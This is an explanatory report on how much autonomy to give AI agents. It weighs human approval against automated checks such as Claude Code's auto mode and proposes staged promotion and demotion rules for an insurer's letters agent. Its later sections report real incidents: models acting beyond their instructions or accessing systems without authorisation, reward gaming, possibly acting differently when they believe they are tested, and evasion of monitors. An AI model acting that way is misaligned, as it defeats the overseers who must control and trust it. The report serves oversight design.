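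There are also many options between full autonomy and approval of every action. The payments agent with daily caps would make small payments alone, but people would still check them and be able to stop the agent. The objection is a good reason to keep those powers to check and stop, but a much weaker reason to have a clerk approve every letter that acknowledges a cracked windscreen. Risk also depends on the task, so a system that only advises on equipment for an oil well could do far more harm than one that sorts folders unsupervised.

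### Whether fixed levels can keep up

In *Towards Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) object to fixed levels of any kind. They argue that authority, autonomy and accountability shift as people and AI systems work together, so rules that assume a fixed arrangement will become outdated. They would instead measure a system's authority to decide, how independently it works, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Categories could remain, but their thresholds would adapt as systems change.

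One reply is that permission doesn't have to change when the system does. If a new model makes the letters agent more capable, the agent's credential can still limit it to opening one claim file. The new model triggers a review, and the agent's permission stays the same until somebody changes it. Fixed levels are also easier to audit, and harder for a manager to adjust to fit an agent's results.

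Engin and Hand's argument is stronger where the written permission depends on what people do. Suppose a clerk reads the first few hundred letters carefully, finds nothing wrong, and by September is approving each one in four seconds. The register still records that a clerk approves every letter, and no software setting has changed, but the agent is now sending letters with almost no review. To notice this, the insurer has to measure how the clerk works as well as record what the agent may do.

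## How much protection human approval gives

If a clerk approves each letter in four seconds, the insurer may lose very little by letting the agent send letters alone. It would lose only the protection that the clerk gives and no other check does. For each letter, that is:

harm prevented = chance of an error × share of errors the clerk catches × cost of an error

Suppose 1 letter in 1,000 contains a serious error, and clerks catch 60% of these, as they did with the planted wrong amounts. Over 200,000 letters a year, they would stop 120 of the 200 errors. At €50 per error, that would save €6,000, or €1,000 if they caught only 10%, but approving the letters takes the clerks 10,000 hours. Approving every letter is therefore worthwhile only if it stops rarer and much worse mistakes, such as sending a diagnosis to a stranger.

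### A test of approval in coding

Much of the evidence on how well people catch an agent's mistakes comes from programming. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for approval before most of these actions. In auto mode, a second AI model checks actions instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's systems.

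Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command would not run even if the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

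| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them. If a company already used auto mode, adding a reviewer like these testers would have stopped about 5% of the commands auto mode missed.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't specify whether it chose at random when the command would appear. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

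### Doubts about the experiment

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers can leave it running for longer. Its staff seem to believe the results, and told Simon Willison, an independent developer, that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. Their use of it doesn't replace a test by someone with no financial interest in the outcome.

The testers also had little to lose. A programmer who approves the wrong command at work may delete their own project, so real users might be more careful. But people are usually more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. Real users would also have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode, so the difference in stakes probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

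A more serious omission is that Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment. Without that figure, the catch rate is hard to judge, because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic does report that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block. That suggests the check isn't stopping everything, but it doesn't show how often the check was right.

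Auto mode also misses some attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that Anthropic worked with, tested it on simulated attacks, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises another test, on tasks where it was unclear what the agent was allowed to do. It reports a high overall miss rate, partly because auto mode doesn't check edits to files within a project.

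### What happened in real use

Anthropic's customer data suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take an action. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they evidently read some requests, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous.

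Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions.

Those users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The flagging may also have picked out harmless sessions more often in auto mode, for example because a block raised an alert. That would lower the share with serious harm even if auto mode had prevented nothing. The grader may have made mistakes too. The field data are weaker evidence than the experiment, in which people and software judged the same commands.

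Many users had already stopped reviewing every action, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. An organisation that requires approval may therefore be getting less human review than it thinks.

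### Evidence from other researchers

No independent group appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment, but some have studied similar questions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. When shown an ordinary approval message, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

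These volunteers caught 45%, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers might see dozens of harmless requests before the only dangerous one. A clerk who sees a serious error once in 1,000 letters is much more like those testers.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, the share they approved rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. The code changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. This is good evidence that people changed how they reviewed agents' work, but not of how many faults they missed. Some reviewers may have learned which parts of the agents'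 code needed attention.

### When the supplier changes the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. Enterprise accounts stayed in manual mode unless someone opted in, Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported. They still started in manual mode in September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

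By early December, Anthropic had changed that page. It now lists auto mode as the built-in default for recent versions of Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor, without limiting this to particular plans. *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) also describes auto mode as the default on every plan. A company's administrators can make manual mode the default or turn auto mode off.

Suppose the insurer's register records that programmers approve each command. A software update could make that untrue without anyone at the insurer deciding to give the agent more autonomy. The IT team should lock the approval setting centrally and hold a review whenever a supplier changes its default.

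### Growing trust

People tend to give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code and other uses of the company's models, newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users.

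Anthropic suggests that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruptions don't show that users were catching dangerous actions. In a sample of interruptions, users most often stepped in to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave the agent alone in over 90% of turns.

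Interrupting also works better for code than for letters. A programmer can often test a change and undo it before it affects customers, but a clerk who spots a bad letter after it has gone out can't take it back. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions taken through its programming interface were irreversible, and gave sending an email to a customer as an example. By that standard, every letter the insurer's agent sends would be irreversible. Anthropic used an AI model to make the estimate, and long coding tasks with many small edits made up a large part of the sample.

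A user's trust can grow even if the agent is unsafe. If an agent does serious harm in 1 session in 1,000, a user has a 47% chance of completing 750 sessions without any (0.999⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 0.47). Users who experience such harm in their 20th session may stop using the product and so be missing from measurements of experienced users' trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also described clicking through familiar requests when they were tired or short of time, so an approval may not reflect trust.

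The insurer's log can look better when clerks pay less attention. In four weeks, the agent writes 16,000 letters, about 16 of them with serious errors. If clerks catch 60% of these errors, they stop about 10 letters and about 6 reach claimants. If they become careless and catch only 20%, they stop about 3 and about 13 reach claimants. Anyone who saw only the errors clerks caught would think the agent had improved, so a falling correction rate is not enough to justify giving the agent more autonomy.

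### Complacency and fatigue

*Approval fatigue* occurs when people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. *Automation complacency* is a failure to monitor a system properly because it usually works. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research on complacency, much of it on aviation. They concluded that it occurs mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't cure it.

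Users of agents are usually in that position. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that they have to get their own work done with the agent while also supervising it. A Drexel University professor says in Inc. Russia that after an AI system has worked reliably for months, employees learn that checking rarely changes the result, yet they are still expected to step in when it fails.

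Sending people fewer requests should reduce fatigue but may do little to reduce complacency. If 1 in 1,000 letters has a serious error, a clerk who reads only 20 a day will see a serious error about every ten weeks. The clerk may well stop expecting to find any, even though the work isn't tiring.

Expertise doesn't always help outside coding either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks possible cancers. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that the insurer's best clerks will avoid similar mistakes.

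An agent can also influence the person who is supposed to check it. In October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four choices of method, the researchers secretly told the agent to favour a randomly chosen one of two reasonable options. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who already preferred the other option switched in 60% of cases. Even so, 52% of those who answered a final questionnaire thought their recommendation mostly reflected their own judgement.

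This doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted bad advice, because following a good argument for a reasonable option isn't a mistake. The effect on their final recommendations was also weaker. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, 54% recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured that, and 36% when it didn't. The same article describes other researchers' experiments that did use wrong suggestions. Among 3,132 people answering difficult questions, accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled.

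The insurer can reduce this influence by having clerks look up the appeal deadline before they open the agent's draft. They may still defer to the agent, but they will know that the two dates differ.

### Which approvals to keep

The insurer should keep human approval where a mistake would be severe or irreversible and the reviewer has the information and time to spot it. If 1 letter in 20 mentions a medical condition, clerks would review 40 of these letters each working day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 1,700 hours a year. That is about a sixth of the current total hours, but more than three times as long per letter. Other letters would need different safeguards, such as the nightly comparison with payment records.

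Anthropic also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants to send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers.

Asking for too many approvals can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers 500. If the reviewer tires, the second system may let through more harm because a dangerous request gets so little attention. This result comes from a model, not a study of real reviewers, so the insurer can't use it to decide how many requests are too many. The insurer could set a daily maximum and make the agent wait once it reaches that limit. That would also help against an attacker who tries to wear the reviewer down with harmless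 requests.

A reviewer also needs to see what an action will lead to. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. It copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send the file, but the request doesn't show where the contents came from.

They tested several ways of presenting such requests. Volunteers who saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, down from 55%. When the same facts were arranged to show the consequence, they approved 24.2%, though this further drop could have been due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the clearer version, compared with 16 seconds with the ordinary message.

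"Send summary to 12 people?" would be a poor approval request from the meeting summariser that found a colleague's diagnosis. A better one would warn that the summary contains medical details from a personnel file and that one recipient works for a supplier. That would give the organiser a realistic chance of stopping the disclosure. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the request should also show whether the action is recoverable.

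Reviewers also need to be able to say no. If the insurer expects each clerk to approve 130 letters a day, a clerk who stops to investigate one will fall behind, so the time spent on rejected letters should count towards the target.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Measuring how many errors reviewers catch is the only way to know how much protection approval gives. Airport security does this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. The insurer's earlier test with 50 wrong amounts measured the average catch rate for all its clerks, but didn't show whether they got worse during the day or missed some kinds of error more than others.

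Suppose six clerks share the 800 daily letters, and the insurer plants 100 errors over four weeks. Half go among the first 30 letters a clerk reads in a day, and half after the hundredth. Clerks catch 35 of the 50 early errors (70%) and 20 of the 50 late ones (40%). If they were equally alert all day, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The insurer should then give each clerk fewer letters, since more training is unlikely to help someone who is tired.

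The insurer also has to count how many sound letters clerks reject, because otherwise a clerk who rejected everything would get a perfect score. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the consequences rejected 14% of the safe requests, while those who saw the ordinary message rejected 8%.

The number of planted errors may affect the result. Over those four weeks, clerks would see 100 planted errors but only about 16 real ones, so they would probably be more alert than usual. The extra alertness is useful, but the measured rate applies only while the tests continue, so the insurer can't assume from one test in January that clerks are as careful in June.

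The time between a draft's arrival and its approval can be a misleading measure of how carefully people review, even though software already records it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, this delay grew to several times its earlier length while reviewers commented less. The work was probably waiting in a queue. Very short times are still a useful warning that review may be careless.

The results shouldn't be used to rank clerks. Each would see about 17 planted errors in four weeks, and a clerk who caught 10 of them could have a true catch rate from about 33% to 82%. Clerks who fear for their jobs also have a reason to warn one another about the test drafts.

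The insurer should plant the severe errors separately, using invented claimants so that the test doesn't expose anyone's medical details. If clerks miss half of the planted diagnoses even with ten minutes a letter, approval gives only weak protection against these errors. Limiting the agent to one claim file at a time would then help more than adding a second clerk.

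## Raising and lowering autonomy on evidence

Once the insurer knows how many errors its clerks catch, it can decide whether a clerk still needs to check every letter. It can expand the letters agent's permissions gradually and withdraw them if results get worse. This procedure starts with the lowest level of autonomy and raises it as the record grows, whereas ExxonMobil's reviewers begin with the highest level a system could handle and work down.

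### Five steps

| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move up | Who approves the move | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Write letters for old claims, which only testers read | 1,000 test letters with few enough errors for drafts to save clerks time | Claims manager | It opens a file outside the test |
| Draft | Suggest wording that clerks edit and send | Fewer than 5% of drafts need a correction, allowing for errors that clerks miss | Claims manager | More than 10% need one |
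| Act with approval | Send a letter once a clerk approves it | Serious errors are within the risk tolerance, and the IT team has tried and failed to exceed the caps | Finance director | An audit confirms a rise in serious errors |
| Act within caps | Send up to 160 acknowledgements of motor claims a day by itself | Three months of daily samples within the limits | Finance director | A breached limit, a failed cap or a new model |
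| Widen the caps | Send more letters a day, or one new kind of letter | The same evidence again for each change | Finance director | The same events as under the first caps |

The claims manager can approve the early steps because a clerk still reads every letter before it goes out. The finance director should decide whether the agent may send letters by itself, because its mistakes would then count against the finance director's loss limit. Whoever approves a step should record in the register what the agent may now do, the figures behind the decision, and what would reverse it.

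Each increase in autonomy should change only one thing. If the insurer doubled the daily number and added letters to brokers in the same week, nobody could tell which change had caused a rise in errors.

The settlement letters are at the third step, and they should stay there until the IT team finds out how another claimant's diagnosis got into a draft in May. The motor acknowledgements can move ahead of the letters because the credential the agent uses for acknowledgements gives it no access to medical details.

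### The Digital Apprentice rule

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, June 2026) proposes a formula for moving a system between levels of autonomy. It points out that existing scales describe the levels but not what should move a system from one to the next. On its own four-tier scale, an agent first observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then produces work that a person approves, and finally acts alone under continuous monitoring. The tier is set separately for each skill, so an agent could acknowledge claims alone while still needing approval for settlement letters.

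The rule divides an agent's work into windows of consecutive outputs. The correction rate is the share of outputs in a window that needed a human correction. An agent moves up a tier only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The correction rate is no higher than a set threshold.
- If the organisation has a validated automatic quality score, enough of the outputs reach the required score.
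- A person has explicitly authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

The first move up, from observing to drafting, needs only the person's authorisation. The system moves a skill down without anyone's permission when the correction rate passes a separate threshold, or when the work looks too unlike what the agent has handled before. To move up again, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

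Weber and Taneja tested part of this system in a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm. One language model wrote answers in the style of a particular professional, and another scored them on six qualities, such as whether they used approved sources. The average score was 0.717 out of 1 when the first model could only search the professional's documents, and 0.957 when it also had structured guidance on the professional's methods.

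The judge model scored these answers before any person had checked them. The pilot also didn't promote an agent and then count its mistakes, so it didn't test whether promotion under the rule is safe. Weber and Taneja present the pilot as an illustration of the mechanism and report no confidence intervals.

### Testing the rule on the letters agent

Suppose the insurer uses windows of 100 letters and a threshold of 5%. Clerks correct 12 letters in the first window, then 9, 6 and 4. The latest rate, 4%, is below both the threshold and the 12% rate from three windows earlier. If there is no automatic score, the agent needs only somebody's authorisation to qualify.

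At 800 letters a day, the agent could produce this record in half a working day. The last window is also too small to support the conclusion. With 4 corrections in 100 letters, the 95% confidence interval for the correction rate runs from about 1% to 10%, so the true rate could be twice the threshold.

If the rate stayed at 4%, the upper limit would fall below 5% only once the margin of error was under one percentage point. The usual approximation gives the number of letters:

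*n* = 1.96² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.01² ≈ 1,500

The exact method requires about 1,850 letters. Either way, it takes two or three working days, which is a short wait before a decision that affects 200,000 letters a year.

The rule also counts only the errors that clerks correct. If they catch half of the errors planted to test them, about 8 of the last 100 letters needed a correction, which is well over the threshold. The fall from 12 to 4 might also mean only that the clerks had become less careful. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic checks with planted errors to detect this, but their formula doesn't use the results.

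The improvement condition causes a different problem, because an agent that is excellent from the start has no room to improve. If clerks correct one letter in every window, 1% is never lower than 1%, so the agent fails. In practice the counts vary by chance, and an agent with a steady error rate sometimes passes because an earlier window happened to be worse:

| Steady share of letters needing correction | Chance of passing any one check |
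|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 4% | 41% |
| 6% | 32% |

These chances hold only if clerks catch every error. An agent with a 6% error rate, which is over the threshold, is almost as likely to pass as one with a 1% rate, which is far below it, and an agent that makes no errors never passes.

### Repairing the rule

The insurer could replace the improvement condition with a check that the agent hasn't clearly got worse. A falling correction rate is a good reason to keep developing a weak agent, but an agent that is already good shouldn't have to keep lowering its rate.

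The organisation should also compare the threshold with the upper limit of the error rate, after allowing for errors that clerks miss. Clerks at the approval step already read 16,000 letters in four weeks, so gathering this evidence requires no extra checking. If they correct 240 letters, or 1.5%, the upper limit is 1.7%. Adjusting for a catch rate of one half doubles that to 3.4%, which is still well below the 5% threshold. Four weeks of letters also cover a range of days, staff and kinds of claim that a single morning's letters can't.

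A clumsy sentence and a wrong settlement amount count equally in the correction rate. A 5% error rate would mean 10,000 faulty letters a year, but the insurer allows only 30 with wrong amounts. The rate is useful for deciding whether drafts are worth having. Before the agent sends settlement letters on its own, the insurer also needs evidence on each serious kind of error. For wrong amounts, the rule of three requires 20,000 letters with no such error.

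Automatic checks can make some of that evidence easier to get. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes a "governance gradient", in which an agent's autonomy depends on how much of its work software can check against the organisation's standards. The insurer's software can already compare amounts with payment records, and it could calculate appeal deadlines too. But no simple script can tell whether a letter to a bereaved family is tactful, so those letters should stay with a clerk for longer. Bakal reports on a deployment at Yahoo, where 67 engineers answered a survey about how the system affected their work. Their answers are evidence that they found it useful, but they don't show that more automatic checks make autonomy safe.

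### Demotion without a meeting

Weber and Taneja have good reason to make demotion easier than promotion. If the insurer demotes the letters agent by mistake, clerks spend about 200 hours a week on unnecessary approvals. If it leaves a faulty agent running, claimants receive bad letters until someone calls a meeting.

The correction rate can no longer warn the insurer of problems once the agent sends letters without review, because nobody is correcting them. The insurer has to keep sampling letters after they go out and count those a clerk would have changed.

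The demotion threshold also needs to be well above the promotion threshold. Suppose both are 5%, and clerks sample 100 letters at a time. An agent with a true rate of 4% would exceed the threshold in about one sample in five, so it would keep moving between the two steps even though its performance hadn't changed. If the insurer demoted the agent only above 10%, that agent would exceed the threshold in about 1 sample in 500. An agent that had worsened to 15% would still exceed it in nine samples out of ten.

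Corrections can rise even if the agent hasn't changed. Weber and Taneja distinguish a decline in the agent's work from a change in the professional's methods or in the scoring. If the insurer's lawyers introduce new wording, clerks may correct every letter until somebody updates the template. The insurer should still put the clerks back before investigating, but it can restore the agent's autonomy quickly if the template was the only cause.

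A demotion also requires staff. Approving every letter takes more than six full-time clerks, and a year later they may all be doing other work. The letters would then wait, or a few overworked clerks would approve them without reading them. The insurer could keep enough trained clerks for the most sensitive letters and decide in advance which of the others can wait.

None of this works if the fault goes unnoticed. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident the company disclosed in July had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It is therefore sensible to start a review when another organisation discloses a failure, but the insurer shouldn't have to rely on such disclosures to find its own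 faults.

### How OpenAI restored a paused model

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the company had given limited internal access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods. Staff told the model to post some results only to the company's chat tool, but it also published them on a public code-sharing site. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured this sort of behaviour. The company paused access to the model in 2026 and then restored it in stages.

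OpenAI then used the failures it had seen to write new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines the whole task as it unfolds and can pause the task so the user can inspect it. Engineers replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and kept monitoring. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

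The order of these steps is a good model for the insurer. The evidence for restoring access is harder to judge, because OpenAI gives no catch rates and ran the replay on the kinds of failure it had designed the safeguards to stop. One miss it called low-severity was a failed attempt to access other employees' computing environments. If the letters agent tried to open another department's files without a good reason, the insurer would probably want to record that as a severe near miss.

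The good results also applied only to that limited use. A day after the post, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, after that attack, OpenAI resumed some smaller training runs and evaluations in August but kept its largest planned run on hold. It wanted the smaller runs to provide evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards first. The Straits Times reports that, after the September pause, OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without internet access. The insurer could likewise bring back the letters agent without its connection to the customer database, and let clerks paste in the few details it needs.

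### What Anthropic kept closed

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments after models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. Its models do part of their learning in these software environments, where they practise tasks and receive rewards for good results. After several weeks, Anthropic reopened most of the paused environments but kept the riskiest closed.

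On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that most of this training had resumed with a new automatic monitor, which it had designed so that training wouldn't reward models for evading it. Some high-risk environments remained closed until a person could review them, and others until an updated monitor was ready. Outside testers could run cybersecurity evaluations again, but only under conditions such as checking before each one that the test environment was isolated.

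Anthropic had already learned that its reviewers could approve environments too quickly. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It required each repaired environment to pass a new certification before returning to training. Even so, Anthropic reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The insurer could require a second signature whenever someone dismisses a warning about an agent it is about to restore.

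Anthropic also had an earlier version to go back to in February, when it found signs that a model was earning rewards without doing the tasks properly and discarded three days of its training. The insurer can't retrain its supplier's model, but it can ask how long version B will remain available after version C arrives.

The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that by October the company had found further cases of models misusing websites and had then limited live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards were reliable. Its updated tools blocked all the reported cases in a test. As with OpenAI's replay, this result is reassuring about known failures but much less informative about new ones.

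The cases show that staged restoration is practical in a large organisation, but not how much harm it prevents, because neither company has published incident rates from before and after its changes.

### Why extend autonomy to low-risk uses

The insurer has a strong case for allowing more autonomy with its motor acknowledgements, although it could avoid all this by leaving a clerk in charge of every letter.

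The first reason is that the possible loss is small. Suppose the agent sends at most 160 acknowledgements a day, and each bad one costs €10 in postage and staff time. If every letter on one day is wrong, the insurer loses at most €1,600. Clerks read 20 of the day's letters each evening and can stop the agent before the next morning. They would almost certainly notice a fault that spoiled every letter. If a fault spoiled a tenth of the letters, they would have about an 88% chance of seeing at least one bad letter (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

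Approving 40,000 acknowledgements a year at three minutes each takes 2,000 hours. Checking the evening samples instead takes 250 hours, which saves the insurer 1,750 hours. At €30 an hour, the saving is €52,500, more than the cost of 30 days on which every letter was wrong.

The clerks could instead spend the saved time on letters where mistakes are more dangerous. They would have enough time to give every letter that mentions a medical condition its ten-minute check, which might make the insurer's letters safer overall even if a few more acknowledgements went wrong.

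A capped trial also shows the insurer things it can't learn while clerks approve everything, such as whether the caps hold in daily use, whether somebody reads the samples, and whether anyone can stop the agent at six in the evening. OpenAI makes a similar argument, citing its paused model, whose failures appeared in limited use after its tests had missed them. This is a good argument for starting with a small trial, but learning this way may do far more harm where a single failure could hurt people outside the organisation. The insurer can tolerate a bad acknowledgement during a trial, but it shouldn't run the same trial with diagnoses.

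### Objections to relying on the record

An agent's record on easy work may not predict how well it will do hard work. Suppose 95% of the agent's letters are routine, with an error rate of 1%, and the other 5% concern disputed claims, with an error rate of 20%. Its overall error rate is about 2%. If the insurer then gives it equal numbers of each, the overall rate rises to 10.5%, although the agent is no worse at either kind.

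Weber and Taneja saw a milder version of this in their pilot. When requests moved to a new topic, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving clear, practical next steps dropped to 0.770. Changing the method of generating answers raised it to 0.905. These scores are only a model's judgements, but they show how an average can hide a weakness that matters to users.

Promoting each kind of letter separately answers much of this objection. Disputed claims would start at the drafting step regardless of how well the agent had handled cracked windscreens. Caps limit the damage if a hard case gets into the routine queue, but they don't make the agent better at handling it.

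A record also applies only to the model that produced it. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while its long-running model often kept looking for a way to continue, so a clean record for the earlier models would have been misleading about the long-running one. A new model should therefore start again at the approval step and build its own record.

Resets are harder to apply to an agent that keeps learning. Under Weber and Taneja's scheme, corrections can affect the agent's answers within hours and may later be used to retrain the model, so the windows in a promotion check may cover several slightly different systems. The insurer could freeze the agent during the check and treat any retrained model as a new version.

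InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) reports, citing an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, that the company doesn't let a new model help speed up further development for 14 days after its training. A wait like this is useful if staff test the model during it, but otherwise it adds nothing to the record.

Success can also make people less careful, and a reset does little about that because it may send the letters back to clerks who have spent six months learning to expect no errors. Caps still limit the loss if software enforces them and nobody raises them just because the last quarter went well. Planted errors can show whether the clerks are still paying attention.

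A system may behave differently when it takes its surroundings for a test, as Anthropic thinks its models may have done in the incidents it disclosed in July. Caps help because they apply however the system behaves. A reset doesn't help, because a new record gathered under the same conditions has the same weakness. Ordinary testing may also miss the problem. Anthropic reported in September that it had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release audits, and that the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to find in advance.

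Caps protect only against the harms that somebody thought to limit. A cap of 160 letters a day doesn't limit what each letter reveals, so the acknowledgement agent also needs its narrow credential. Before widening a cap, the finance director could work out the loss if the agent's good record turned out to be a poor guide to its future performance. If the agent sent all 800 daily letters on its own and every one was wrong, at €50 each, the insurer would lose €40,000 in a day. If nobody noticed for seven working days, as happened with one wrong amount in May, the loss would be €280,000. That is nearly three times the yearly limit, so however good the agent's record looks, the director should refuse to widen the cap until a daily check can reliably catch such a fault.
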